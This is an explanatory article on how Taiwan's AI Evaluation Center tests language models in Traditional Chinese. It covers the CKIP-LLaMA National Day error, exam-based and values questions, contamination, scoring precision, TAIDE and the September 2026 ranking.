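# How Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center Tests Language Models in Traditional Chinese

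## What AIEC is and why Taiwan tests language models itself

Taiwan's AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC) is a government centre that tests artificial intelligence, mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) launched it in December 2023. On 2 September 2026, the ministry published AIEC's results for 188 models from Taiwan, the United States, Europe, China and elsewhere. 吳 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster, in *數發部台灣主權AI評測出爐 本土模型「雅婷智慧」奪第4*, that the tests covered the Chinese used in Taiwan, knowledge of Taiwanese society, and what the ministry calls Taiwan values.

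### Traditional and Simplified Chinese

Chinese has two written standards. Mainland China simplified many of its characters in the 1950s and 1960s, while Taiwan kept the older forms, now called Traditional Chinese. The character for "country" is 国 on the mainland and 國 in Taiwan. Software can convert between the two scripts quickly and mostly correctly, but some simplified characters correspond to more than one traditional character. For example, 发 can stand for either 發 ("to send out") or 髮 ("hair").

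Converting simplified characters to traditional ones doesn't remove differences in vocabulary. "Software" is 軟體 in Taiwan and 软件 on the mainland. A converter that works character by character turns the mainland word into 軟件, which a Taiwanese reader will understand but would not normally write. A few words are misleading, such as 土豆, which means "potato" in Beijing and "peanut" to many people in Taiwan. Institutional terms also differ because the institutions do. Taiwan's legislature is the Legislative Yuan, while the mainland's is the National People's Congress.

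This last kind of difference is the hardest for a user to notice. Suppose an employee in Taipei asks a chatbot, in Traditional characters, how much severance pay the law requires. The answer should come from Taiwan's Labor Standards Act, but a model trained on far more text about the mainland's Labour Contract Law may apply that instead, in faultless Traditional Chinese that gives the employee no sign of the error. Lin Yi-ching, the digital minister, made the same complaint when presenting the September results, saying that models can reply in Traditional Chinese and still apply another country's political narrative, legal system or social context. Lin's example, which 吳 also reported, was the press, which people in Taiwan expect to act as a watchdog on the government but which in China is the government's mouthpiece.

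Language models lean towards the mainland because of their training corpus, the very large body of text they learn from, which developers gather mostly from the web. The Chinese text behind ChatGPT and other mainstream models comes mainly from Simplified Chinese online content, according to 科技新報's *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式 AI，對抗中國內容影響* (2026), which relays an article in Nikkei Asia. The leading developers do not publish their training data in full, so this is a journalist's description and not a measurement, but the mainland's population of about 1.4 billion, compared with Taiwan's 23 million, is enough to make it plausible.

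Taiwan has little text of its own to set against this. In December 2025 MODA opened an official training corpus with 600 million tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A year later the corpus held 6.5 billion, with contributions from more than 200 government bodies (報新聞, *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens*, 2026). Meta trained Llama 2, a model from 2023, on about two trillion tokens, some three hundred times as many. Taiwanese people write far more than the official corpus contains, since it includes only text that agencies and publishers have agreed to release for training. The Ministry of Environment supplied about 3.5 billion of the 6.5 billion tokens, in the form of research on subjects such as water quality and climate, from which a model would probably learn little about how people in Taiwan talk.

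### The model that gave the wrong National Day

Converting text to traditional characters without changing its content can leave a language model giving answers that are wrong for Taiwan. In October 2023 this happened with CKIP-LLaMA-2-7b, a trial model that the Chinese Knowledge and Information Processing (CKIP) lab at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, had put online. When a user asked the date of National Day, the model gave China's, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. Ting and Chung (2023) reported in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* that Academia Sinica then took the model down.

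Other, worse answers stated that the model was Chinese and that Xi Jinping was the leader of Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in publicising the story, also tested the model. In *环球时报记者亲测发现:台“自研”人工智能显示台湾属于中国*, its reporter 徐 asked which country Taiwan belonged to and got the answer "China". The article dates the model's release to 6 October and its withdrawal to 9 October, the eve of Taiwan's National Day. It also repeats an exchange from Taiwan's Central News Agency, in which a user asked the model who had made it. The answer named a laboratory at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and gave the model's birthday as 7 February 2023 and its nationality as Chinese.

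Academia Sinica explained that a small team had built the model with limited funding. The team had started with Llama 2 and trained it further on a smaller set of examples. According to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024), the researcher had taken Simplified Chinese data for those examples from two open-source datasets and converted the characters to Traditional ones. An example that answers "When is National Day?" with 1 October would still give that answer after the conversion.

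Lee Yuh-jye, a research fellow at Academia Sinica, gave the Taipei Times a slightly different explanation. He said the trouble came from Chinese web content that had reached the model through Llama 2. The two explanations point to different stages of training, and the birthday in the model's self-description favours the first. Meta's main training data for Llama 2 stops in September 2022, so a birthday in February 2023 almost certainly came in later, when others trained the model further. Either way, the source was mainland text. The script of the answers didn't show this, but questions that any Taiwanese schoolchild could answer did.

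### Founding and structure

AIEC opened two months later, on 6 December 2023, at National Taipei University of Technology. The affair does not seem to have prompted its creation, since the government's AI action plan for 2023 to 2026 already listed the centre among its tasks. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, attended the launch, along with developers from Meta, Microsoft and TAIDE, Taiwan's state-funded family of language models. According to Taipei Tech's *Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023), the centre was meant to build a fair and reliable way of evaluating AI products in Taiwan, and to align Taiwanese testing with international standards so that products which met them could be sold abroad.

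The Administration for Digital Industries (ADI), part of MODA, oversees the centre. Two public research bodies carry out the work: the Industrial Technology Research Institute, which does applied research for Taiwanese industry, and the National Institute of Cyber Security. AIEC consists of two committees. One sets policy and promotes the evaluation system, and the other advises on whether the test items are technically sound and complete.

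In March 2024 ADI published draft guidelines for this system, 數位發展部數位產業署's *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), which separate testing from verification. A developer applies to a testing laboratory, which runs the tests and writes up the results. A verification body then assesses the written evidence. An accreditation body certifies that both organisations are competent to do their work. Testing and verification are usually separated so that whoever runs a test does not also judge the results. However, the draft leaves a gap in this separation by letting the developer supply the written evidence in place of an accredited laboratory.

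ADI wrote the guidelines for the five industries MODA oversees (information, telecommunications, broadcasting, cyber security and internet services), and no company has to follow them. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which the legislature passed in December 2025, is a framework law that lays down principles and leaves most detailed duties to later rules. MODA had taken over drafting the bill in February 2025, and the cabinet approved it on 28 August, according to the ministry's October report to the legislature (數位發展部, 2025). MODA announced no compulsory testing when it presented AIEC's results in September 2026.

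The range of AIEC's work has grown. In April 2025 MODA brought together 28 government bodies, including the health and transport ministries and the financial regulator, to share its experience of building tests so that each could set up its own for the AI in its field. The 數位發展部 report also names companies whose models the ministry had helped to test, including the chip designer MediaTek and the research institute of Hon Hai (Foxconn), the electronics manufacturer. By September 2026 ADI wanted other ministries to supply the laws, rules and expert knowledge of their fields as a basis for AIEC's tests. *讓你的AI懂臺灣！數位發展部公布臺灣主權AI評測結果，攜手產官打造可信任AI生態系* (邱, 2026) lists finance, law, education and medicine as the intended fields.

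### The ten properties

AIEC's general framework lists ten properties that a trustworthy AI system should have. Little of it is specific to Taiwan, and ADI drew on foreign sources, citing the European Union's AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. The 2024 draft defines all ten properties but sets out tests for only five.

| Property | What ADI means by it | Test in the 2024 draft |
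|---|---|---|
| Safety | The system does not harm people, property or the environment, even when part of it fails | None |
| Explainability | People can find out why an input led to an output | None |
| Resilience | The system adapts to new environments, needs and conditions | None |
| Fairness | The system treats groups and individuals equally | Change a personal trait in a question and see whether the answer changes |
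| Accuracy | Outputs come close to the true result | Check whether outputs use Taiwanese vocabulary |
| Transparency | Users can learn about the system's purpose, training data and design | None |
| Accountability | The developer answers for what the system does | None |
| Reliability | Performance holds up under noise and unexpected input | Three tests with keywords and wrong characters |
| Privacy | The system does not expose facts about individuals | Search the answers for identity, telephone and credit card numbers |
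| Security | The system withstands attack and misuse | Enter hostile instructions and inspect the reply |

The draft procedure is largely automatic. The tester's software sends questions to the model through its programming interface and checks the replies. The developer must provide the model's settings, such as the one that controls how much its answers vary between attempts, so that the tested version matches the one in use.

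In the first reliability test, the tester picks several words from a database of Taiwanese terms, writes a short passage around them, and asks the model to extract the keywords. In the second, the model writes a passage from a single word and then has to recover that word. In the third, the tester puts a wrong character into a short sentence, or swaps two characters, and asks for a translation to see whether the model still recognises the word. The fairness test covers sixteen traits, including race, religion, pregnancy and family care. To test security, the tester tries to make the model reveal its hidden instructions or break its own rules, a technique called prompt injection.

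ADI defines accuracy as closeness to the true result, but its only accuracy test checks word choice. The test would flag a model that writes 軟件 for "software", but not one that puts National Day on 1 October, as long as the sentence used Taiwanese words. The Academia Sinica model might therefore have passed. AIEC's later questions on Taiwanese society and values partly address this gap.

ADI's draft uses four levels of risk borrowed from the European Union's AI Act, which was also still a draft at the time. It recommends its tests for language models in the "high" level, which includes software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. Chatbots fall under "limited" risk, where the company decides whether to test.

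### A pass and a ranking

Companies seek out the test. In October 2025 a Taiwanese firm, APMIC, announced that its language model ACE-1-24B had passed AIEC's trustworthiness test. The headline of mashdigi's *APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* presents it as one of the first trustworthy Traditional Chinese models in Taiwan. A buyer can take the pass as a sign that an outside body has examined the model, but it doesn't show whether ACE-1-24B is better or worse than any other model. The word "trustworthy" also doesn't show which of the ten properties AIEC examined. Unless the centre had added to its methods since March 2024, it could have tested five of them at most.

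For the public ranking of September 2026, by contrast, AIEC asks many models questions about language, society and values and sorts them by score, without passing or failing any of them. When inviting companies to work with AIEC, Tang said the centre preferred an agreement that would let it test models before their release, but pointed out that it could test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without asking permission. This helps explain how the list grew so long. According to Taiwan News, AIEC had assessed 163 models by late July 2026, five weeks before it published results for 188.

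APMIC appears in both exercises because one of its models also finished in the top twenty of the ranking. A model can do well in one exercise and badly in the other, since one tests answers to questions about Taiwanese society and the other tests whether the model can be prompted to give out details such as someone's telephone number.

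## How AIEC tests language, local knowledge and values

AIEC's ranking combines three sets of questions. The first two, on the Chinese language and on Taiwanese society, come from Taiwan's university entrance examination, the General Scholastic Ability Test (GSAT). The third, on Taiwan values, does not come from an existing exam.

### From submission to score

Developers can submit their models to AIEC, or AIEC can download an open-weight model and run it. TAIDE was tested first, as a pilot. In 2024 Tang invited other developers to take part, and MODA's transcript of the meeting lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as present. Tang offered them continuing reports on whether each new release had improved or got worse, based on questions they might not get from anyone else. AIEC could also test many closed models through the paid interface that ordinary customers use, so a model in the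 ranking wasn't necessarily submitted by its developer.

An online guide, 総合編集組's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* (2026), describes how a company gets a certificate. The company files its technical manuals and connects its model to the testing system, or hands the model over for offline testing if the use is sensitive. It can then try a free mock test of about 1,725 public questions before the formal test, which uses a confidential question bank. These details need confirmation because the guide contains errors. For example, it places GPT-5 in a 2024 round of tests, but OpenAI released that model in August 2025.

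ADI's 2024 draft guidelines contain sample code for asking a model a question. The code sends the Chinese for "please translate the English sentence into Traditional Chinese", then the sentence, then the word "answer". It also has five settings, including a limit on the length of the reply and the "temperature", which controls how random the reply is. The ministry did not say in its September announcement whether AIEC asks exam questions in the same way. Such details can change a score. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tight length limit would cut them off too early. At a high temperature, a model may choose B on one run and C on the next.

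Marking is also harder than it looks, even for multiple-choice questions. National Taiwan University's lecture slides *語言模型能力檢定* (2024) describe a question whose correct answer is option B. One model replies "B", another "the answer is b", and a third "1". If option B is 1, all three are right, but a program that searches for a capital B would accept only the first. Testers can tell models to reply with only a letter, but models don't always follow that instruction.

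Another method is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the four letters, ignoring its reply. The slides show a case where B is the most probable of the four, but the model was about to write "3", which is wrong. It is unclear whether that should count as a correct answer. Companies that sell closed models often withhold these probabilities, so a test of both open and closed models probably has to be scored from the replies.

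In its announcement, MODA said that AIEC used "scientific methods", but did not give the marking rules, the number of questions or the weights for combining the test's three parts. By contrast, *Evaluation Strategy*, from a group at HKU Business School in Hong Kong that also tests language models, describes three kinds of marking: by conventional software, by another language model and by human experts. It scores closed-ended questions by the share answered correctly.

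The weights could decide which of two models ranks higher. Suppose one model scores 95 on language, 90 on society and 70 on values, and another scores 85, 85 and 90. If all three parts count equally, the second model ranks higher, with 86.7 to the first's 85. If language and society each count double, the first ranks higher, with 88 to 86. Separate scores for each part would let readers apply their own weights. AIEC has given at least some of these before. Wang reported in *APMIC's Traditional Chinese model ACE-1 ranks in global top 5* that the May 2026 round had a "Taiwan values" measure alongside the overall rank.

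### The exam questions

AIEC tests language with questions from the last five years of the GSAT's Chinese paper, and local knowledge with questions from the social studies paper, which covers history, geography and civics. Using an exam has advantages. Specialists write the questions, more than 100,000 students take the exam each year, and teachers and newspapers scrutinize the answers in public. The examiners also had no stake in which language model would do well.

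A familiar type of question in Taiwanese Chinese exams asks which sentence has no wrong character. An invented example might offer the idioms 按步就班, 再接再勵, 一股作氣 and 破釜沉舟. Only the last is correct. The first should be 按部就班, "to follow the proper order". The wrong character, 步, sounds the same as 部 and means "step", so the mistake looks reasonable. To answer correctly, a model has to know the idiom, not just guess from the meaning.

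However, the mainland uses the same four-character idioms, so a model trained on converted mainland text could get this question right. The same goes for much of the classical literature in the exam. A pronunciation question would better distinguish Taiwanese usage from mainland usage, since the standard readings of some characters differ. For example, 期 ("period") has a rising tone in Taiwan and a high level tone on the mainland.

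The language score mainly measures reading, because a model that answers with a single letter doesn't have to write any Taiwanese Chinese. It could answer every question correctly and still use 軟件 for "software" in conversation. ADI's draft has a separate test for this kind of word choice, but the ministry did not mention it as part of the ranking.

Social studies questions are more specific to Taiwan. Suppose a civics question describes a woman who has lost her final appeal and believes the law applied in her case violates the constitution. It asks whether she can take her complaint to the legislature, the cabinet, the Constitutional Court or the Control Yuan, which investigates officials. In Taiwan, the answer is the Constitutional Court. On the mainland, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress interprets the constitution, so a model relying on mainland law would tend to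 choose "the legislature". This invented question resembles the severance-pay problem, in which a chatbot gives the law of the wrong country.

Even so, choosing the right court from four options is easier than naming it unprompted. The options in an exam question show that the subject is Taiwan, but a user who asks for legal advice may give no hint of that except the script they type in.

Essays are harder to include. The GSAT's writing paper is separate from the rest of the Chinese exam, and in 2021 students were asked to write about what they would do if they had a new refrigerator, which has no answer key. According to the National Taiwan University slides, BLEU and ROUGE, the standard automatic measures for translations and summaries, compare wording with a reference text, but an answer can differ from the reference without being wrong. That problem would be far worse for a personal essay.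 MODA said only that the questions came from the Chinese and social studies papers. AIEC could use human markers or a second language model to grade essays, but with 188 models to test, it seems more likely to have left them out.

Pictures are another problem because some models accept only text. This mostly affects social studies, where many questions depend on a map, chart or photograph. AIEC could drop these questions, but that would remove much of the geography. It could replace each picture with a written description, but the description may give away what the student was supposed to notice. It could also show the pictures to the models that accept images. If it then gives text-only models no marks on these questions, those models lose points for lacking vision, whatever they know about Taiwan. Timmy Lin, speaking about AIEC's plans, said the centre was developing tests for models that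 handle several kinds of input, but the ministry has not said whether the ranking uses any of them.

### How AIEC chooses the values questions

According to 吳, the digital minister, Lin Yi-ching, said the values questions chosen are all ones on which Taiwan's ruling and opposition parties agree with each other but not with China. Lin's example was the role of the press, which all the parties in Taiwan want to be a watchdog and Beijing does not.

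The first condition protects the test from party politics. Without it, the right answers might change after an election, and opposition voters would have good reason to distrust the ranking. But it also means the test can't cover the questions on which Taiwanese people disagree, the largest of which is how Taiwan should deal with Beijing. The Kuomintang accepts the "1992 consensus", under which both sides say there is one China but differ on what that means, and the Democratic Progressive Party rejects it. A good answer on such a subject would describe both positions fairly. A model that always took one party's side could still get full marks on the values test, because no question would touch on the dispute.

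Political parties may also agree on an answer that much of the public doesn't share. In its press release, the ministry referred to views with "a certain consensus" in Taiwanese society, a looser standard than Lin's, and did not say how it had established that consensus. AIEC could survey Taiwanese people and report, for each question, what share chose the answer it marks as correct.

The second condition excludes everything that Taiwan and China have in common. Respect for education and a duty to care for elderly parents matter to many people in Taiwan, but they don't qualify if Beijing endorses them too. Much of the Taiwanese opinion that remains is common to other democracies. An American or French model could answer that the press should hold the government to account without any knowledge of Taiwan. The test should therefore be good at detecting models that repeat Beijing's positions,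 but less good at distinguishing a model with detailed knowledge of Taiwan from one that has only absorbed the political views of the English-language web.

### Knowing a view and giving it by default

Accounts of the test also differ on what a high score means. The ministry's press release, which 邱 carried, says that AIEC assesses a model's understanding of Taiwan values. Taiwan News describes the same criterion as "alignment with Taiwan's values". 中央社's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026) lists the ability to understand Traditional Chinese, the ability to understand Taiwanese society, and "Taiwan values", without mentioning understanding in the third item.

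The difference matters because someone can explain a view without sharing it. A historian can explain what Soviet officials thought newspapers were for and still disagree with them. Similarly, a model may be able to describe what people in Taiwan expect of the press but give a different account when the user hasn't asked about Taiwan.

The wording of the question determines which of these a test measures. "What do people in Taiwan expect of the press?" tests knowledge, while "What should the press do?" prompts the model to take a position. Asking for a short school text about newspapers in Traditional Chinese, without mentioning politics, would show what the model does when it isn't prompted to take one. A model could do well on the first and badly on the third. Lin's complaint that models answer in Traditional Chinese while applying another country's political narrative concerns the third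 case.

If AIEC asks only multiple-choice questions about Taiwan, it measures knowledge and leaves default behaviour mostly untested. MODA outlined the press example without giving the wording of the question or the options, so the announcement doesn't show which kind of question AIEC used. Asking each question with and without the word "Taiwan" would distinguish knowledge from default behaviour with fairly little extra work. A large gap between the answers would mean that the model knew the Taiwanese view but did not give it by default.

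### Contamination

Taiwan's exam centre publishes GSAT papers and answers soon after each exam, and newspapers and cram schools then reprint them with explanations. The questions are therefore on the web, where developers gather training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. This problem, called contamination, can raise a score without a matching gain in ability.

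Researchers can look for memorisation by changing the questions. National Taiwan University's *有關大型語言模型能力評量* (2025), a later set of lecture slides, discusses how many benchmark answers models may have memorised and cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers rewrote primary-school maths problems with new names and numbers. The models' scores fell, although the problems still required the same method. Exam questions on Chinese or civics are harder to rewrite than maths problems, but a tester can at least shuffle the options or reword the passage.

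AIEC could also compare exam years. For a ranking published in September 2026, the last five years should mean the exams of 2022 to 2026. Students sat the 2026 exam in January, after developers had finished gathering data for some of the ranked models. If one of those models did much worse on the 2026 exam than on the earlier ones, a likely explanation would be that it had memorized answers to the earlier exams. Students' results would help AIEC check whether the 2026 exam was harder.

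Contamination is unlikely to raise every model's score by the same amount, so it can distort comparisons between models. A developer that trains on Taiwanese study guides, perhaps because they contain a lot of clear text about Taiwan, exposes its model to these questions more than a developer in California or Beijing does. Larger models also tend to memorise more of their training data.

The ministry said that the language and society parts of the ranking came from past exam papers, which are public. The guide by 総合編集組 describes a confidential question bank and says that AIEC uses uncontaminated test data. That would address these concerns, but the guide is describing the formal test for certificates. The values questions may be less exposed, depending on how many of them AIEC has released.

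### How much a few points mean

A score also depends on which questions are in the test. A model that gets 90 out of 100 might get 87 or 93 on another 100 questions of the same kind. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is √(p(1−p)/n) for a share p of correct answers on n independent questions. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the score is 90 plus or minus about 6.

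More questions narrow the interval, but slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number:

| Questions | Standard error at 90% correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 points | about ±11 |
| 100 | 3.0 points | about ±6 |
| 200 | 2.1 points | about ±4 |
| 1,725 | 0.7 points | about ±1.4 |
| 22,690 | 0.2 points | about ±0.4 |

A GSAT Chinese paper has a few dozen questions, so five years of papers would give the language part closer to 200 questions than 1,000. The true error is probably somewhat larger than the formula gives, because several questions often share a reading passage, and a model that misreads it may get them all wrong. The values part could be even less precise if it has only a few dozen questions.

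Comparing two models can be easier, because both answer the same questions. Suppose one model gets 92 out of 100 and the other 88. If they had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the 4-point gap would be about 4.2 points, and the gap would mean little. Now suppose they answered the same questions and were both right or both wrong on 96 of them, while only the first model was right on the other four. The standard error falls to about 2 points, because a hard question that both models get wrong no longer adds noise to the comparison. The evidence is still weak, because if the models were equally good and each disagreement were a coin toss, all four would go to the same model one time in eight.

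To make this calculation, a reader needs the answers to each question, not just the totals. With 188 models in one list, many adjacent models are likely to be a point or less apart, and a different set of questions could easily change their order.

### TMMLU+ and other benchmarks

There are other tests like AIEC's. *Advancing the Evaluation of Traditional Chinese Language Models* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from MediaTek's research arm, found few broad benchmarks for Traditional Chinese. It listed some existing benchmarks, such as DRCD, in which a model has to find answers in Wikipedia passages. The paper proposed a wider suite, built partly from existing datasets. One part, TMMLU, used multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects.

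The Taiwanese company iKala then built a successor, TMMLU+, which has about six times as many questions as TMMLU, with 22,690 across 66 subjects. Google and Meta have used it to test their models, according to *AI 夠不夠「台」，誰說了算？* (2026), an article that iKala sponsored in the magazine 數位時代. With this many questions, the overall score has very little sampling error. Each subject averages about 340 questions, so the scores for law or geography alone are much less precise.

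TMMLU+ is open source, so anyone can download the questions and run them on a model, which makes its results easier to check than AIEC's. The questions can also end up in any developer's training data, so TMMLU+ has the same contamination problem as the GSAT. Its large number of questions makes scores very precise, but a model that has memorised some of them will still score too high.

In September 2026 iKala released version 1.1, after reviewing all 66 subjects and updating questions on law, society and government policy whose answers had changed. AIEC's exam questions can go out of date in the same way. Taiwan lowered the age of majority from 20 to 18 on 1 January 2023, a year after students sat the 2022 GSAT. If a question from that exam depended on the age of majority being 20, a model that answered according to the current law would be marked wrong unless AIEC had updated the answer.

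## How TAIDE and other models have scored

AIEC does not appear to have published a score for TAIDE, the first language model it tested. In 2026 the centre published rankings of many models, and at least one company advertised its place in them.

### How TAIDE was built

The Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) is a family of Traditional Chinese models. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) funds it, and the National Applied Research Laboratories (NARLabs), which run the country's supercomputers, develop it with university researchers. NSTC released the first public version in April 2024. Government offices were among the intended users, since they could not send confidential documents to ChatGPT.

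The team built its first release, TAIDE-LX-7B, from the version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The Academia Sinica model that got National Day wrong started from the same version, so the two differ in what each team did next.

TAIDE's developers began by adding nearly 25,000 Chinese characters and words to Llama 2's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model uses to read text. Few of the original 32,000 tokens were Chinese. Llama 2 splits a character missing from the list into bytes, usually three, and each byte takes up one token. Because the model can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, it has room for about 1,365 such characters. The developers then trained the model on roughly 40 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text by having it predict the next token, as Meta had done in the original training.

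The last step was fine-tuning on about 128,000 sample conversations, which teach a model to follow instructions. Academia Sinica's researcher had taken such examples from mainland datasets and converted the characters. TAIDE's team generated its own, using Llama 2 models it had trained for the purpose. The conversations covered translation, summaries, programming, general knowledge and "Taiwan values". At least one Taiwanese developer was therefore training for something like AIEC's third criterion two years before the 2026 rankings.

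This method let the team change base models quickly. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, and the TAIDE team trained a version from it in only four days, according to 台灣事實查核中心's *台版ChatGPT「TAIDE」為何重要?*, an interview with Tsai Tzong-han, who led the project's model group. Later releases started from Llama 3.1 and then from Gemma 3, an open-weight family from Google. Each new base model gives TAIDE the benefit of training that Meta or Google paid for, along with whatever the base model learned about Taiwan from those companies' data.

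### TAIDE's own test

The developers tested the first two models on five office tasks: translation in each direction, summaries, articles and letters. They used 500 prompts, and GPT-4 marked the replies out of ten.

| Model | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Summary | Article | Letter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| TAIDE from Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
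| TAIDE from Llama 2 (7 billion) | 7.2 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 6.1 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Tsai told the Taiwan FactCheck Center that TAIDE was close to GPT-3.5 on these tasks and good enough for commercial use. The average scores support the comparison with GPT-3.5. The seven-billion-parameter TAIDE also averages far higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with most of its lead coming from writing articles and letters. Llama 2 often answers Chinese prompts in English, which probably explains scores as low as 2.6. In translation into English, where the answer should be in English, the same Llama 2 model comes within 0.2 points of TAIDE.

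GPT-4, an American model, was the test's only grader, and it may not lower the score of a letter full of mainland Chinese vocabulary. None of the five tasks requires knowledge of Taiwan's courts, history or politics. TAIDE could therefore do well on this test and badly in AIEC's ranking, or the reverse.

### TAIDE as a pilot

AIEC's pilot could have filled this gap, but Tang gave no score when telling foreign developers in 2024 that the evaluation of TAIDE had begun. The minister presented the pilot as a way to improve AIEC's own testing as well as the models. TAIDE suited that purpose because its weights were public and it was also a government project, so AIEC could discuss strange results with its developers before testing a company's product.

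Two years later, TAIDE was absent from news about the ranking. 吳 mentions three Taiwanese developers with models in the top twenty in September 2026, and NARLabs is not one of them. TAIDE may have ranked lower, or AIEC may have left it out of that round. A low rank would not be surprising, since TAIDE's models are small. The Gemma 3 version has 12 billion parameters, less than half as many as the highest-ranked Taiwanese model.

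### From May to September 2026

AIEC published results on 6 May 2026. Most of what is known about them comes from APMIC, a Taiwanese company whose ACE-1-24B model passed AIEC's separate trustworthiness test in 2025. Wang reported that APMIC had announced its ACE-1 model finished in the top five overall and first on Taiwan values.

The company reported this result itself, though AIEC could easily have contradicted it. If ACE-1 led on values but not overall, at least one other model must have beaten it on language or on knowledge of society. That would fit a specialised model from a small developer. A company can teach a model the expected answers about the press or elections with a fairly small set of examples, but reading classical Chinese well takes much more training.

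The values result is also useful to APMIC commercially. The company sells AI systems that customers run on their own machines, and it was aiming its newest one at banks and government, according to TechNews' *主權 AI 延伸企業層級，APMIC 瞄準金融和政府推 PrivStation 2 方案* (2026). Government buyers in particular may want assurance that a chatbot will not repeat Beijing's positions. In December, at an event for MODA's training corpus, APMIC described training its models on Taiwanese text and then applying them in law, cyber security and finance, 報新聞 reported.

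Lin, the digital minister, said on 29 July that 163 models had been tested, Taiwan News reported. The number reached 188 on 2 September.

The field changed in quality as well as size. TechNews' *OpenAI 應美國政府要求有限預覽！最新 GPT-5.6 三款模型定價公開* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in late June in three versions, of which Sol was the most capable. The September winner was therefore not yet a product when AIEC published its May results. APMIC's best model finished somewhere between fifth and twentieth in September, so it may have stayed in the top five. If it fell, new competitors could explain some of the drop, even if the model answered every question as well as before.

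### The September ranking

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the first three places, and the Taiwanese company Yating came fourth. The sizes in this table are Lin's, as 吳 reported them.

| Place | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI (US) | Over 1 trillion |
| 2 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | Over 1 trillion |
| 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | Over 1 trillion |
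| 4 | A Yating model | Yating (Taiwan) | 30 billion |
| Between 5 and 20 | An APMIC model | APMIC (Taiwan) | Not given |
| Between 5 and 20 | A Hon Hai model | Hon Hai Research Institute (Taiwan) | Not given |

MODA gave no total or part scores in its press release, which 邱 carried, so Yating could have been a tenth of a point behind Google or ten points behind. Its lead over the fifth-placed model is also unknown. A small gap could be sampling error.

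Google's place in the ranking is odd because Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025 and Google had released newer models by the time of the ranking. AIEC may not have tested all of them, or some may have done worse. Memorised exam answers are unlikely to fully explain the result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data stops in January 2025, a year before students sat the most recent exam.

The website Arena ranks models differently, by having users compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. For the same week, 31 August to 6 September, *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) listed three Anthropic models at the top: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, AIEC's winner, was not among them. All of Arena's top ten were within 15 points of each other, and a model with a 15-point lead should win about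 52% of the votes against the other model. With gaps this small, slight differences in what a test rewards can easily change the order.

Arena also gives some idea of what to expect from Chinese models. The highest-ranked, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 12th, with 1,489 points to the leader's 1,507. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was 20th and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was 22nd. Users would have preferred Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 only about 53% of the time in a direct comparison.

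The 188 models that AIEC tested included Chinese ones. None placed in the top four, and MODA did not give their results in its press release. If they ranked far down the list, the values questions would be a better explanation than a general lack of ability, at least for Kimi K3. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". AIEC deliberately asks about matters on which Taiwan's parties disagree with Beijing, so a Chinese developer that follows those rules should expect to lose marks.

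Such a model might still do very well on the language questions, but a school looking for a reading tutor could not tell that from its overall rank.

### What Yating's fourth place means

The model that came fourth was probably a version of FedGPT, although 吳 gives only the company's name, Yating. Yating is best known for an app that turns Mandarin speech into text. FedGPT is its main product for companies and runs entirely on the customer's own computers. *雅婷智慧與群環簽署MOU 推最懂台灣的標準化地端AI* (中央社, 2026) describes FedGPT as Yating's own development and Taiwan AI Labs, a private research organisation, as its strategic partner, but *雅婷智慧推全地端AI平台 「FedGPT」獲2027年台灣精品獎* (潘, 2026) credits both organisations with building it.

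Lin said that Yating's model, with 30 billion parameters, was smaller than the three ranked above it, used less power and did not necessarily need a large computing centre. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not normally publish the sizes of their models, so "over a trillion" is best read as an estimate, but Yating's model would still be smaller unless that estimate is far too high.

In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters fills 60 gigabytes. It fits on a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters fills 2,000 gigabytes and needs at least 25 such chips. A hospital that will not let patient records leave the building could afford one chip much more easily than 25.

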